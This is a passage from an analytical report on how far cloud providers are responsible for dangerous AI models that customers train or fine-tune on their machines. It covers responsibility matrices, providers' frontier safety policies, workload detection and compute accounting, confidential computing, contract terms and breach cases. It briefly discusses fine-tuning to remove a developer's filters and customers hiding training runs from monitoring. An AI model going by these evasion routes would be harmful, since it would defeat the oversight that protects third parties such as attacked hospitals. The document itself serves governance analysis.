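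If the start-up publishes the weights, nobody can monitor how people use them. AWS's table includes limiting the release of model files, which is a reason not to publish them, but AWS describes the control's purpose as protecting the files.

A provider may also examine a customer's model if it decides to offer that model to its own customers. According to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*, Microsoft checks some of the models in its catalogue for malware, backdoors and tampering. It also put DeepSeek R1 through a safety evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Microsoft still tells customers to decide for themselves which developers to trust. These checks depend on Microsoft offering the model, so they wouldn't cover a model trained by a start-up that only rents Microsoft's machines.

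### Does "safety" cover the unlisted tasks?

The frameworks' broad entries arguably already cover the unlisted tasks. Microsoft's slide includes "model safety", and CoSAI makes the customer accountable for all "AI-specific security and safety". On this reading, the customer is responsible for a dangerous capability and the provider is not.

That is probably what the words mean, but "safety" assigns an owner without specifying a task. An entry for patching specifies what the customer must do, so an auditor can check whether it was done. CoSAI also puts safety outside its scope, so it is unlikely to have meant one phrase in an appendix to settle who deals with dangerous models.

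The frameworks don't include the people a dangerous model could harm. CoSAI identifies eight kinds of party, all of which build, supply, run, govern or use an AI system. A hospital that criminals attack with the start-up's model doesn't fit any of these roles. The start-up may have legal duties to the hospital, but the frameworks don't specify them or address whether the provider has any.

Some laws place duties directly on developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, written before the bill became law, its main duties would fall on developers that use an extraordinary amount of computing and have annual revenue above $500 million. These duties included publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up of 20 people would be unlikely to meet the revenue condition, however capable its model was.

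### Managed training and hosted fine-tuning

The start-up could use a managed training service, such as AWS's SageMaker, instead of bare virtual machines. As with a managed database, the provider would then look after more of the software underneath the training run. The start-up would still choose the data, decide what to train and own the result, so it would be no less responsible for the model. AWS accordingly leaves a customer who trains a model on SageMaker in Scope 5, and CoSAI lists SageMaker beside ordinary virtual machines as an example of IaaS.

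In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies data, the provider uses it to adjust an existing model, and the provider may keep the new weights. AWS classifies this as Scope 4. On Bedrock, AWS stores the fine-tuned model in an area of its own storage service that AWS controls, although it describes the model itself as controlled by the customer. The customer can add a layer of encryption with its own key, and whoever runs the model then needs permission to use both the model and the key.

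A provider that holds the weights could screen the training data before using it, or test the new model before letting the customer run it. It lacks these options when it rents out bare machines. AWS's table leaves the cleaning of fine-tuning data to the customer and lists no check by AWS, but the table is a list of customers' tasks, so AWS may do more than it shows. Amazon says it trains its own models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers. That may help if the start-up fine-tunes an Amazon model, but not if it downloads another company's weights and fine-tunes them on rented machines.

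Fine-tuning can also help a customer avoid someone else's safeguards. AWS gives the example of a health application that needs anatomical words that the model developer's filters block. The customer usually can't change those filters, so AWS suggests moving to Scope 4 or Scope 5. This is reasonable for a health company, but a customer could do the same to remove a restriction on attack software, unless the developer or the provider has prepared for it.

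The frameworks differ on who is accountable for a fine-tuned model. CoSAI's table makes the original model developer accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for carrying it out. If a start-up fine-tuned another company's model to attack software, the original developer would be accountable for a change it hadn't made. Elsewhere, CoSAI counts anyone who "significantly" modifies a model for distribution as a model developer, which would make the start-up accountable. CoSAI doesn't say how much modification is significant. AWS gives the customer control of both the fine-tuning data and the result, which is simpler and seems fairer when the original developer had no say in the fine-tuning.

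### The providers' own safety frameworks

Amazon, Microsoft and Google train large models themselves, and each has a policy for dangerous capabilities, usually called a frontier safety framework. In it, the company describes which capabilities would worry it, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model has one. These policies fill many of the gaps in the responsibility frameworks, but mainly for the companies' own models.

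Amazon's policy covers "frontier models developed by Amazon". One of its thresholds would fit the start-up's model. A model reaches it if it gives a moderately skilled person substantial help in discovering valuable new software flaws and automating attacks on them, beyond what public research and existing tools provide. Amazon checks for this using automated tests, expert attackers and uplift studies, which compare a group attempting a task with the model to a group attempting it without. If a model reaches the threshold, Amazon won't deploy it until adequate safeguards are in place. Amazon also reviews its training data to remove material that could lead to unsafe behaviour.

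If Amazon had trained the start-up's model, it would have had to do all this before release, but the start-up could train the same model on the same AWS machines without doing any of it. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a disclosure about its AI practices, likewise applies the policy to the company's Nova models and mentions AWS as the business that sells AI services.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", meaning Microsoft's own models. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of human control and harmful manipulation, although Microsoft is still working out how to assess the last two. Microsoft runs preliminary tests during and at the end of the main training phase, after later training, and before deployment. If a model shows signs of a dangerous capability, Microsoft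 tests it more thoroughly and rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft must reduce a high or critical risk to medium before deployment, and it pauses development if it can't.

Microsoft's policy applies to another company's model only when Microsoft itself fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOPs, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is more computing than the start-up's entire training run used. The rule wouldn't apply if an Azure customer fine-tuned the same model just as heavily. However, Microsoft may reassess a model when it first lets customers fine-tune it.

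Microsoft's wider internal rules have a similar scope. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that the company's revised standard applies to "the models, platforms, and applications we develop and deploy". "Platforms" could include Azure as a product, but a standard for Azure is different from a standard for the models customers train on it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also about Google's models. Google defines a frontier model partly by whether its abilities approach or exceed those of "other Google models", and assesses a new one before first releasing it outside the company. According to the framework, some precautions would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Google sells computing to some of those organisations, but its commitments in the framework concern what it does with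 its own models.

There are good reasons for this narrow scope. Microsoft's policy grew out of voluntary commitments that it and 15 other AI labs made as developers in May 2024. A developer can change its data, retrain a model or delay a release. A cloud provider would need access to a customer's model to test it, which would undermine the confidentiality the provider sells. Even customers whose models pose no danger might then move to a competitor.

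These reasons show that the provider is badly placed to test the customer's model uninvited, but the model may still need testing. A provider could instead ask large customers whether they had tested for a few named capabilities and what they found. The three companies already have the thresholds and much of the expertise, so writing such a questionnaire wouldn't be especially hard, though deciding what to do about a bad answer would be harder.

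Microsoft once took a larger part in reviewing a customer's models. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes a Deployment Safety Board that the company ran jointly with OpenAI. The two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them to review several frontier models before release, including GPT-4. The reviews included checking for new capabilities and considering adversarial test results. This shows that a provider and a developer can share the work when both want to, although OpenAI was an unusual customer because Microsoft had also invested in it.

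### When the provider is renting too

The start-up's provider may not own the data centre or the machines. Microsoft, for example, told investors in 2024 that it was leasing data centres as well as building them. The start-up might rent from a small AI cloud company, which rents servers from a large provider, which leases the building from a property company. The AI cloud company and the large provider would then each be a customer in one contract and a provider in another.

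The usual responsibility matrix still works for each contract separately. The start-up relies on the small cloud company for physical security, and that company relies on the large provider, which relies partly on its landlord. If someone steals a disk, each company can blame its supplier. CoSAI warns that isolated contracts "create operational blind spots" in systems with many vendors. It recommends recording which party is accountable for each component, but the start-up can't do that for a supplier it doesn't know about.

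The large provider's customer is the small cloud company, not the start-up training the model, so its records may show a single large order without showing who is training what. To ask about dangerous capabilities, the large provider would have to ask the small company, which didn't train the model. The small company knows the start-up but may have fewer staff to assess its answers. A duty assigned only to "the provider" could therefore fall on the wrong company, or on two companies that each expect the other to act.

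### When the provider has invested in the developer

Some providers know far more about a customer than the original doctrine assumes. The FTC studied three partnerships, using documents it had ordered five companies to hand over. In January 2025, its staff published these figures, drawn from public reporting and company statements.

| Partnership | Provider's investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
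|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The provider invested in the developer, which had to spend much of the investment on the provider's cloud. One provider noted in an internal document that it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

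The developers also got discounted computing, and OpenAI got a supercomputer that Microsoft built exclusively for it. The providers got equity or a share of profits, as well as a share of revenue and, in some cases, influence over the business. At least one partnership let the provider's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic.

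The knowledge that providers could gain from the partnerships is more important for safety. According to FTC staff, the partnerships gave providers access to model specifications, development methods, and the processes for testing and deploying models. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one provider had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to continue the work itself.

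The start-up's provider knows roughly how many chips it has rented out, but a provider with engineers inside a developer may know what the developer is training, how, and how well it is going. Such a provider can't easily argue that it isn't responsible for a model because customers' work is private. The FTC's evidence doesn't prove that any provider knew of a particular danger. FTC staff were studying competition, removed or combined many details to protect confidential information, and warned that not every term applied to every partnership. The providers had negotiated access for commercial reasons, and an engineer there to speed up a model has no obligation to ask what else it can do.

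These partnerships also give the provider mixed incentives. As an investor, it loses money if a dangerous model causes a scandal, so it has a reason to press for careful testing. But it also loses money if the model is released late, and its cloud business earns more when the developer trains and sells more. Whether investment makes a provider more careful probably depends on whether it expects to suffer for harm the model causes. That depends partly on how courts treat investors who are also suppliers.

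An episode in June 2026 suggests that a provider can act on its concerns about a partner's model. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Arab News, states that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among technology leaders who raised security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models with senior US officials. The government feared that people could bypass Claude Fable 5's restrictions and use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic shut down models worldwide after national security orders.

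The account of Jassy's role came from one unnamed person, and it doesn't show how Amazon learned of the problem. Amazon could have learned of it as an investor, as the company that runs Claude on Bedrock, or by testing the model as any customer might. The start-up's provider could have learned of a problem only by testing the model after the start-up had released it.

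## What a provider can see of a customer's training run

Providers usually leave duties with the customer, saying they cannot see what the customer is doing. That is true of parts of a training run, but a provider knows how many chips the customer is renting because it needs that number to bill for them.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, studied what providers know by reading the privacy policies of large and small firms and interviewing six commercial providers. The information they describe falls into three groups:

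- **What billing and operations already reveal:** who is paying, which chips the customer has and for how long, and the patterns of power use and network traffic.
- **What a provider can infer:** whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, and roughly how much computing it has used.
- **What requires access to code, data or weights:** what the training data contain, what the model can do, and whether its safeguards work.

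### What billing and operations already reveal

A provider typically holds a customer's name, billing address, payment details and network addresses, and sometimes a government identity document. According to Heim and colleagues, customers can fake much of this. They can hardly fake how many chips they rent or for how long, because the provider's own systems assign the machines and meter their use. A provider may therefore know exactly how much computing a customer rented but be wrong about who the customer is. This is less of a problem for the largest training runs, because few customers can rent tens of thousands of chips, and a provider could investigate each of those customers.

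Providers also monitor their machines to find faults. Most record power use and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip's processor and memory are.

A large training run is hard to overlook in a data centre's power supply. The chips all compute at the same time, each on its own share of the data, then exchange results and repeat. Computing takes far more power than exchanging results, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip maker NVIDIA studied readings from real training jobs because they were concerned that these swings could damage power stations. The swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, and most repeat between once every five seconds and three times a second.

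Some operators now smooth these swings by giving the chips extra work whenever power use drops. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes doing this for training jobs in Oracle's cloud. On a 100-megawatt cluster described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), smoothing removed the training pulses completely and slowed the work by less than 3%. Someone with only the building's power readings could then miss the training run, but the provider that installed the smoothing would still know it was hosting training jobs.

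### Telling training from serving

A customer with 25,000 busy chips might be training a model or serving one (running a finished model for its users). The difference matters because only training produces a new model. Workload classification means inferring what kind of computation a customer is running without reading its code or data.

The simplest clue that a customer plans a large training run is its order. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought large-scale training was much more likely when a customer requested tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a very fast network. They also expected the chips in a training run to stay about equally busy, exchange data in regular patterns, and have little contact with the internet. Serving a model requires more internet traffic because users send requests and receive replies.

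*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a working cloud, where researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong wanted to find out why customers' training jobs were running slowly. The platform's staff knew which machines each customer rented but not which jobs ran on them, because customers kept their settings private. However, the network switches already recorded which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. The researchers treated chips that communicated with each other as part of the same job, then used the size and timing of the exchanges to work out how each job divided its model and data among the chips.

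Using one minute of these records, the system found 19 training jobs on 2,880 chips. For five jobs of 1,024 chips each, it identified the division of work with 100% accuracy. It also reconstructed the timing of a training run with an error below 0.3%. The tests used jobs belonging to internal customers, who could confirm the answers. The results show that a provider can, without opening a file, work out settings its customers had kept private. They don't establish that the system can tell training from serving, because the researchers were looking for training jobs on a training platform.

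Three studies tested more directly whether training can be distinguished from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) used nine standard readings from NVIDIA chips, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and recorded the current in five-second samples. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) designed a method that looks for the rhythm of training in readings from a single power meter for a whole facility.

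| Study | Information used | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Network records | A working cloud platform | Found 19 training jobs on 2,880 chips |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Standard chip readings | Nine chip models, in groups of up to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy, with false alarms for about 3% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables | One H200 chip | 97% accuracy in separating training, serving and non-AI work |
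| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a whole facility | Simulated data | Detected at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate |

These figures are better than the 95% that Heim and colleagues cited from earlier research, but that research had a different task, sorting AI workloads into ten types of model. Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would hold in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. The newer studies only partly answer this doubt. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and their training examples involved adjusting existing models, so their accuracy figure may not apply to a new model trained on thousands of chips.

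These methods also face practical obstacles. Kimpson and colleagues' method needs at least two power readings a second, but the 100-megawatt cluster's routine logs keep only one averaged reading every few seconds. The method would also mistake other work with a similar rhythm for training. Rahman and Tajdari's chip readings pass through software, and the customer controls the guest operating system on a rented virtual machine, so a provider would need a way to collect the readings from its own side of the shared-responsibility boundary. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) argue that current chips offer few readings an outsider can trust, and explore timing and memory delays as an alternative.

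Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem, because most customers aren't training large models. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 workloads, of which 10 are large training runs. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, it would flag about 30 other workloads along with the 10 large runs, so three out of four flags would be wrong. The provider could avoid most of these mistakes by first excluding customers with too few chips for a large run. If that left the 10 large runs and 10 other workloads, the provider should expect less than one false alarm.

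A provider can also ask customers what they are running. Heim and colleagues suggested that large customers declare this and that the provider check the declaration against its own data, following up when the result is unclear. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) develops this idea using five-second samples of the current a chip draws. One of its detectors learns from labelled examples of training. Another uses no examples of training and checks whether the current fits the declared work. A mismatch doesn't prove that the customer lied, but it gives the provider a specific discrepancy to ask about.

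A customer that wants to hide a training run can make all of these methods less reliable, but doing so usually makes the run slower or more expensive.

### How much computing a run used

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computing a customer has used. The basic formula is:

**total FLOPs = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation**

Peak speed is the most FLOPs that one chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

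Suppose a customer rents 25,000 chips for 116 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOPs per second. There are about 10^7 seconds in 116 days, so the maximum is:

**25,000 × 10^7 × 10^15 = 2.5 × 10^26 FLOPs**

The run would use 0.75 × 10^26 FLOPs at 30% utilisation and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%. A US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOPs until the government rescinded it in January 2025, and this customer's run would cross that threshold at 40% utilisation. The provider's billing records contain the number of chips and the hours, and the provider can look up the chips' peak speed. But it doesn't know the utilisation, so it can't tell from billing records alone whether the run passed 10^26 FLOPs.

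Peak speed is also somewhat uncertain, because a chip can work faster when it uses less precise numbers. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26 for the same cluster. They may have assumed a lower peak speed or left a margin. A reporting rule would have to specify which peak speed to use.

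A provider can still rule out a reportable run in many cases from billing records alone, because they put an upper limit on how much computation the customer could have done. The start-up that rented 1,000 chips for 30 days could have performed at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOPs, roughly a fortieth of 10^26. But a small run on the right data could still produce a useful tool for attackers.

For the larger customer, operational data could narrow the range. Network records might show whether the 25,000 chips worked on one job or several. Utilisation readings, which measure how busy the chips were, would also help, but a busy chip isn't necessarily doing much training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same training job with and without encryption and got identical utilisation readings, although the encrypted run performed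 about 12% fewer FLOPs per second. Power use is also an imperfect guide, because it doesn't rise in proportion to useful work and power smoothing adds arithmetic that doesn't contribute to training.

The customer can usually calculate its utilisation from its training logs. A provider could ask for that figure and check whether it was plausible. But if the customer used more than one provider, as Anthropic does with Amazon and Google, each provider would still see only the part of the work run on its own hardware.

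The customer could also show what else it did with the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed this for agreements between countries, though they thought it could also support domestic rules. A data centre would keep a register of its chips' activities and show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. In the example above, the customer rented 69.6 million chip-hours. Reaching 10^26 FLOPs would take about 27.8 million chip-hours even at full speed. If the customer could prove that it used more than about 42 million for other work, the provider would know that the rest were too few to reach 10^26, whatever the utilisation.

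### What the model learned

Two start-ups could rent identical machines and use the same software to train models of the same size and design, one on reports of software flaws and the other on recipes. The chips would perform the same operations on different numbers, so the companies' bills, power use and network records would look almost the same. Better workload classification wouldn't help the provider tell which model could assist a cyberattack.

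Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could not verify such details without direct access to the customer's code or data. With full access, the provider could search the training data for attack programs, but it couldn't identify the model's capabilities by reading its weights. It would have to run and test the model, much as Amazon's policy requires Amazon to do with its own models. The provider might be unable to check the safeguards during training, because the start-up could add its filters later and run them on another company's machines.

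On ordinary rented machines, though, customers rely partly on the provider's promise not to look at their data. Encryption normally protects stored files and data travelling over a network, but the chips have to decrypt data to work on them. Asad and Grunseid explain that a model's weights are then readable in memory to anyone with enough control over the host system, and the provider controls that system. According to Heim and colleagues, providers don't access customers' data without permission unless they must do so to keep their systems running or to comply with the law. One good reason for this policy is that an employee who could freely inspect a customer's weights could also steal them.

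### What confidential computing hides and what it could prove

Confidential computing uses a technical barrier, rather than the provider's promise not to look, to keep the provider from seeing a customer's code, data and weights. These stay inside a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, even while the chips are using them. The hardware encrypts them with keys that the provider's host software never holds. NVIDIA's chips also switch off detailed profiling tools in this mode because those tools could leak protected information. Providers already sell machines with this protection. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes, for example, that Google Cloud supports confidential virtual machines with H100 chips.

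Confidential computing blocks access to the customer's data and model but leaves much of the evidence for workload classification and compute accounting. The provider would still know who was paying, how many chips the customer had and for how long, and it could still measure power use. Encryption would also conceal the content of messages between machines, but not necessarily their size and timing, which Jiang and colleagues used.

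Confidential training is harder to use for the largest runs. Asad and Grunseid found that it was about 10 to 13% slower with ordinary 16-bit numbers on a single machine with eight chips. They didn't test training across several machines, but the confidential mode blocks the fast direct transfers between machines that large runs usually rely on. A run on 25,000 chips would probably slow down much more. A new hardware standard may remove this obstacle, but for now customers with very large runs probably depend mainly on the provider's promise not to look.

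Confidential computing could also let a customer prove something about its model without handing the model over. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes customers using it to prove specific facts to a provider or regulator. For the start-up that is training a model to find software flaws, a proof might work like this:

1. The start-up and its provider agree on a program that tests how well a model can attack software.
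2. The start-up loads the program and its model into the protected environment.
3. The hardware creates a signed record of the software it loaded, a step called attestation. The provider checks the signature and confirms that the right program is running.
4. The program tests the model and releases only the score.

The provider would learn how the model performed without seeing its weights. It would also need to know that the tested model was the one the start-up had trained and planned to release, since the start-up could otherwise submit a weaker one. Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming that the code and weights in the test match those used in training or deployment.

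A valid signature proves that the agreed program ran, but not that it was a good test. A model might get a low score because the test was too easy to fail or missed the most dangerous skills. Scher and Thiergart described the science of evaluating models as in its early stages. They also doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed that the protection works, so their paper doesn't settle the security question.

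Proving what happened during training is harder still. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated techniques for doing this in commercial use. One method they discussed for verifying training data required the customer to share sensitive data with the verifier, which defeats much of the purpose.

### Which duties the visibility argument defeats

Providers have a good argument against having to guarantee that customers' models are safe, because they see too little of the training run. A provider renting out bare machines can't judge a model's capabilities from its power use, and it would have to break its promise of confidentiality to inspect the training data or test the model uninvited. Confidential computing prevents it from doing either. For the same reasons, a provider shouldn't have to certify a customer's safeguards unless the customer cooperates.

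A provider's limited view of a training run doesn't rule out duties that depend on information it already has. It can check the identity of its largest customers, record their chips and hours, and calculate the maximum computing each could have used. It can also ask large customers about their training runs and capability tests, and the fact that it may not be able to verify every answer is a weak reason not to ask.

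A provider can respond to a credible warning without seeing inside a model. If a hospital showed that the start-up's model was attacking the hospital's systems from the provider's machines, the provider could identify the account and suspend it. Heim and colleagues rated such account-level action as highly feasible. But they considered it impossible at the time to block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, so the provider might have to stop the start-up's harmless work as well. Suspension would also achieve little if the start-up had already published the weights.

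Duties that depend on a provider inferring what a customer is running are harder to judge. If a classifier that is right 98% of the time flags a customer, the provider has good reason to ask questions, but should hear from the customer before stopping an expensive training run. A provider can reasonably be expected to investigate strong signs of an undeclared run, but not to detect every such run.

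The visibility argument is much weaker for hosted fine-tuning and for a provider whose engineers work inside the developer's company. It is stronger when one provider rents machines from another. The machines' owner may have the power and network records while only the reseller knows the customer's name, so neither could match the training run to the customer on its own.

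## How contracts and responses to breaches apply the division

A provider that can't see what a model does could still agree to pay for damage the model causes, much as an insurer covers drivers it never watches. The customer agreement determines whether it does, and can leave the customer paying even for a failure on the provider's side.

### What the customer agrees to pay for

AWS's *Customer Agreement* (2026) turns the customer's half of the matrix into obligations. The customer is responsible for "properly configuring and using the Services", for protecting its accounts and content, and for all activity in its account, even by a stranger, unless that activity results from AWS breaching the agreement. Google Cloud makes the customer responsible for its passwords and "for any use of its Account". The terms for one service from CoreWeave, the specialist AI cloud, make the customer "solely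 responsible" for all activity in its accounts, authorised or not.

AWS commits to less in its agreement with customers than the responsibility matrix assigns to it. It promises to use "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, but it supplies its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that content will be secure. The contract is also the entire agreement between AWS and the customer and replaces anything AWS told the customer earlier, which reinforces AWS's notices that the matrix isn't a contract. CoreWeave includes its responsibility table in its terms of service, which may give the table more legal weight.

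Two other clauses, the liability cap and the indemnity, largely determine who pays for losses. A liability cap limits what one party can owe the other. Under AWS's agreement, neither side can owe more than the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months, and neither can claim lost profits or the value of the customer's content. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a legal claim. The customer must defend AWS against third-party claims about the customer's use of the services and pay any resulting losses, and the cap doesn't apply to this obligation.

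Suppose the start-up that is training a model to find software flaws pays AWS a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour to run 1,000 chips for 720 hours, a total of $1.44 million. A thief then exploits a flaw in AWS's virtualisation layer and steals the weights, which cost $20 million to develop. The shared-responsibility model assigns that layer to AWS. Under the contract, however, the start-up would have to show that AWS's measures were unreasonable, and even then it could recover at most $1.44 million. It might recover far less, because the weights probably count as the start-up's own content.

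Now suppose criminals use the released model to attack a hospital, and the hospital wins $50 million from AWS in court. The start-up would owe AWS the $50 million plus AWS's legal defence costs. A company of 20 people couldn't pay that, so AWS would still bear most of the loss. The indemnity protects a provider best when the customer can pay, but customers with money are also the most likely to negotiate different terms.

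The cap applies to both parties, but the customer's indemnity is broader than AWS's. In the same agreement, AWS indemnifies the customer only against claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property, while the customer indemnifies AWS against almost any claim about the customer's use of those services. Google Cloud's terms are somewhat more favorable to the customer, whose indemnity covers its own applications, projects and data, along with prohibited uses of the service, except to the extent that the claim arises from Google's own breach. The general indemnity that customers give AWS has no such exception, though AWS's *Recent Changes* records that the company added references to legal limits in September 2025.

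Google Cloud's *Service Terms* contain the clause closest to the start-up's position. They define a "Customer Model" to include any model that a customer creates without using one of Google's pre-trained models. Google disclaims all liability arising from the customer's use of such models and excludes them from its indemnities. The clause applies regardless of how dangerous the model is or how much Google knows about it.

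These are standard terms, and large customers can negotiate different ones. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta incorporates security standards and service-level objectives as exhibits. In another negotiated agreement, CoreWeave promises to build features the customer asks for unless this is technically or commercially impracticable. The start-up would probably have to accept AWS's standard terms, which AWS can change by posting a new version on its website.

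### The right to intervene

AWS may suspend a customer immediately on giving notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to the services "or any third party". The hospital would count as a third party, so AWS could cut off the start-up to protect it. The agreement doesn't require AWS to do so, but it does require customers to "immediately suspend" any of their users whom they find causing a violation.

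Google normally asks a customer to correct a violation of its usage policy within 24 hours, although another clause lets it suspend the customer immediately. Google's terms give outsiders no rights except those expressly stated. The hospital could report the start-up to Google and ask for a suspension, but it couldn't use the contract to force one.

The AWS *Service Terms* (2026) also require customers to supply information about their content when AWS reasonably requests it to check compliance. Google goes further and reserves the right to review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation, although technical barriers may still prevent it from reading the data. If a provider has some reason to check compliance but never asks a large customer what it is training, it has therefore chosen not to use a power it already has.

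### Where providers accept liability

Providers are more generous about copyright. Companies that use generative AI worry that a copyright owner will sue them if a model reproduces a book or photograph. To reassure these customers, AWS, Google and Microsoft each offer to defend them against such claims and pay any judgment, subject to conditions. The three providers treat customised models differently.

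| Provider | Its own model, unchanged | Its own model, customised by the customer | A model the customer trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Covered, for listed services | Covered, unless the customisation caused the infringement | Not on the list |
| Google Cloud | Covered, for listed services | Covered, if the customer had the rights to its data | Expressly excluded |
| Microsoft | Covered, for named products and on conditions | Covered, according to an earlier press comparison | Outside the named products |

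The NZ Herald reported that Google's indemnity did not cover models that customers had fine-tuned, while Microsoft's did. Google's current terms do cover fine-tuned models. Customers chose the fine-tuning data under both versions of Google's terms, so a change in who controlled the data doesn't explain the new coverage. Google may have decided that the extra protection was worth offering.

Amazon's indemnity comes even closer to covering customer-trained models. *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke 'Novella' frontier models*, from SiliconANGLE (2025), describes a service that lets companies build their own models from Amazon's Nova family for $100,000 a year. AWS includes "Nova Forge Models" in its uncapped copyright indemnity. The exclusion for infringement caused by customisation presumably still applies, so AWS may not cover claims that arise from the customer's own data.

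AWS also monitors these models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* explains that automated classifiers look for harmful content when a customer runs such a model on SageMaker Inference, with no human review of inputs or outputs. AWS can therefore accept some liability for a customer-built model, and check it for misuse, when the model is part of a product AWS wants to sell.

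The conditions can make the protection narrower than it sounds. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires Azure OpenAI customers to instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test their application for copied material, and keep a report of the results. Those who generate open-ended text or code must also turn on particular filters. A customer who makes a claim must prove it did all of this. Berry (2025), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, expected few customers to meet the conditions.

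Leaving out models trained from scratch is arguably reasonable. Customers don't know what data Google used to train its own models, but the start-up chose its own data, so it is better placed to avoid infringement. However, these indemnities cover only intellectual property. If a hospital sued a customer because Google's own model had helped an attacker, the indemnity wouldn't apply, even though Google had trained and tested the model. Control over a model therefore explains only part of what providers agree to pay for. Copyright cover also helps to sell AI services, and copyright losses are probably easier to estimate than those from a serious cyberattack.

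### Capital One's firewall

The standard example of a customer-side failure is the 2019 theft of data from Capital One, an American bank. Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, scanned AWS accounts for configuration mistakes and found one in a firewall that Capital One ran on a rented virtual machine. Thompson got the firewall to request temporary login credentials from AWS's internal metadata service, which supplies them to virtual machines. Those credentials had permission to read Capital One's stored files.

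The files held data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, including roughly 140,000 US Social Security numbers. AWS responded that its systems had "functioned as designed" and that the intruder got in through a misconfigured application. This was accurate under the shared-responsibility model, because Capital One had configured the firewall and given it more access than it needed.

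Capital One's banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. The bank later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action in which Amazon was also a defendant.

Two US senators, Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, thought AWS shared the blame and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. They argued that Amazon knew about this kind of attack and that its competitors had already protected their metadata services against it. In November 2019, AWS released a version of its metadata service that requires an extra step before handing over credentials, which blocks many such attacks, but customers had to choose to enforce it. Although Capital One had made the mistake, the design of AWS's service made it so damaging, and only AWS could change that design.

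### Snowflake's passwords

Snowflake sells a data-storage and analysis service that runs on machines rented from AWS, Microsoft and Google. In 2024, criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated, notified roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. Malware had collected many of the passwords from infected computers, sometimes years earlier, and the customers had never changed them. The affected accounts also lacked multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

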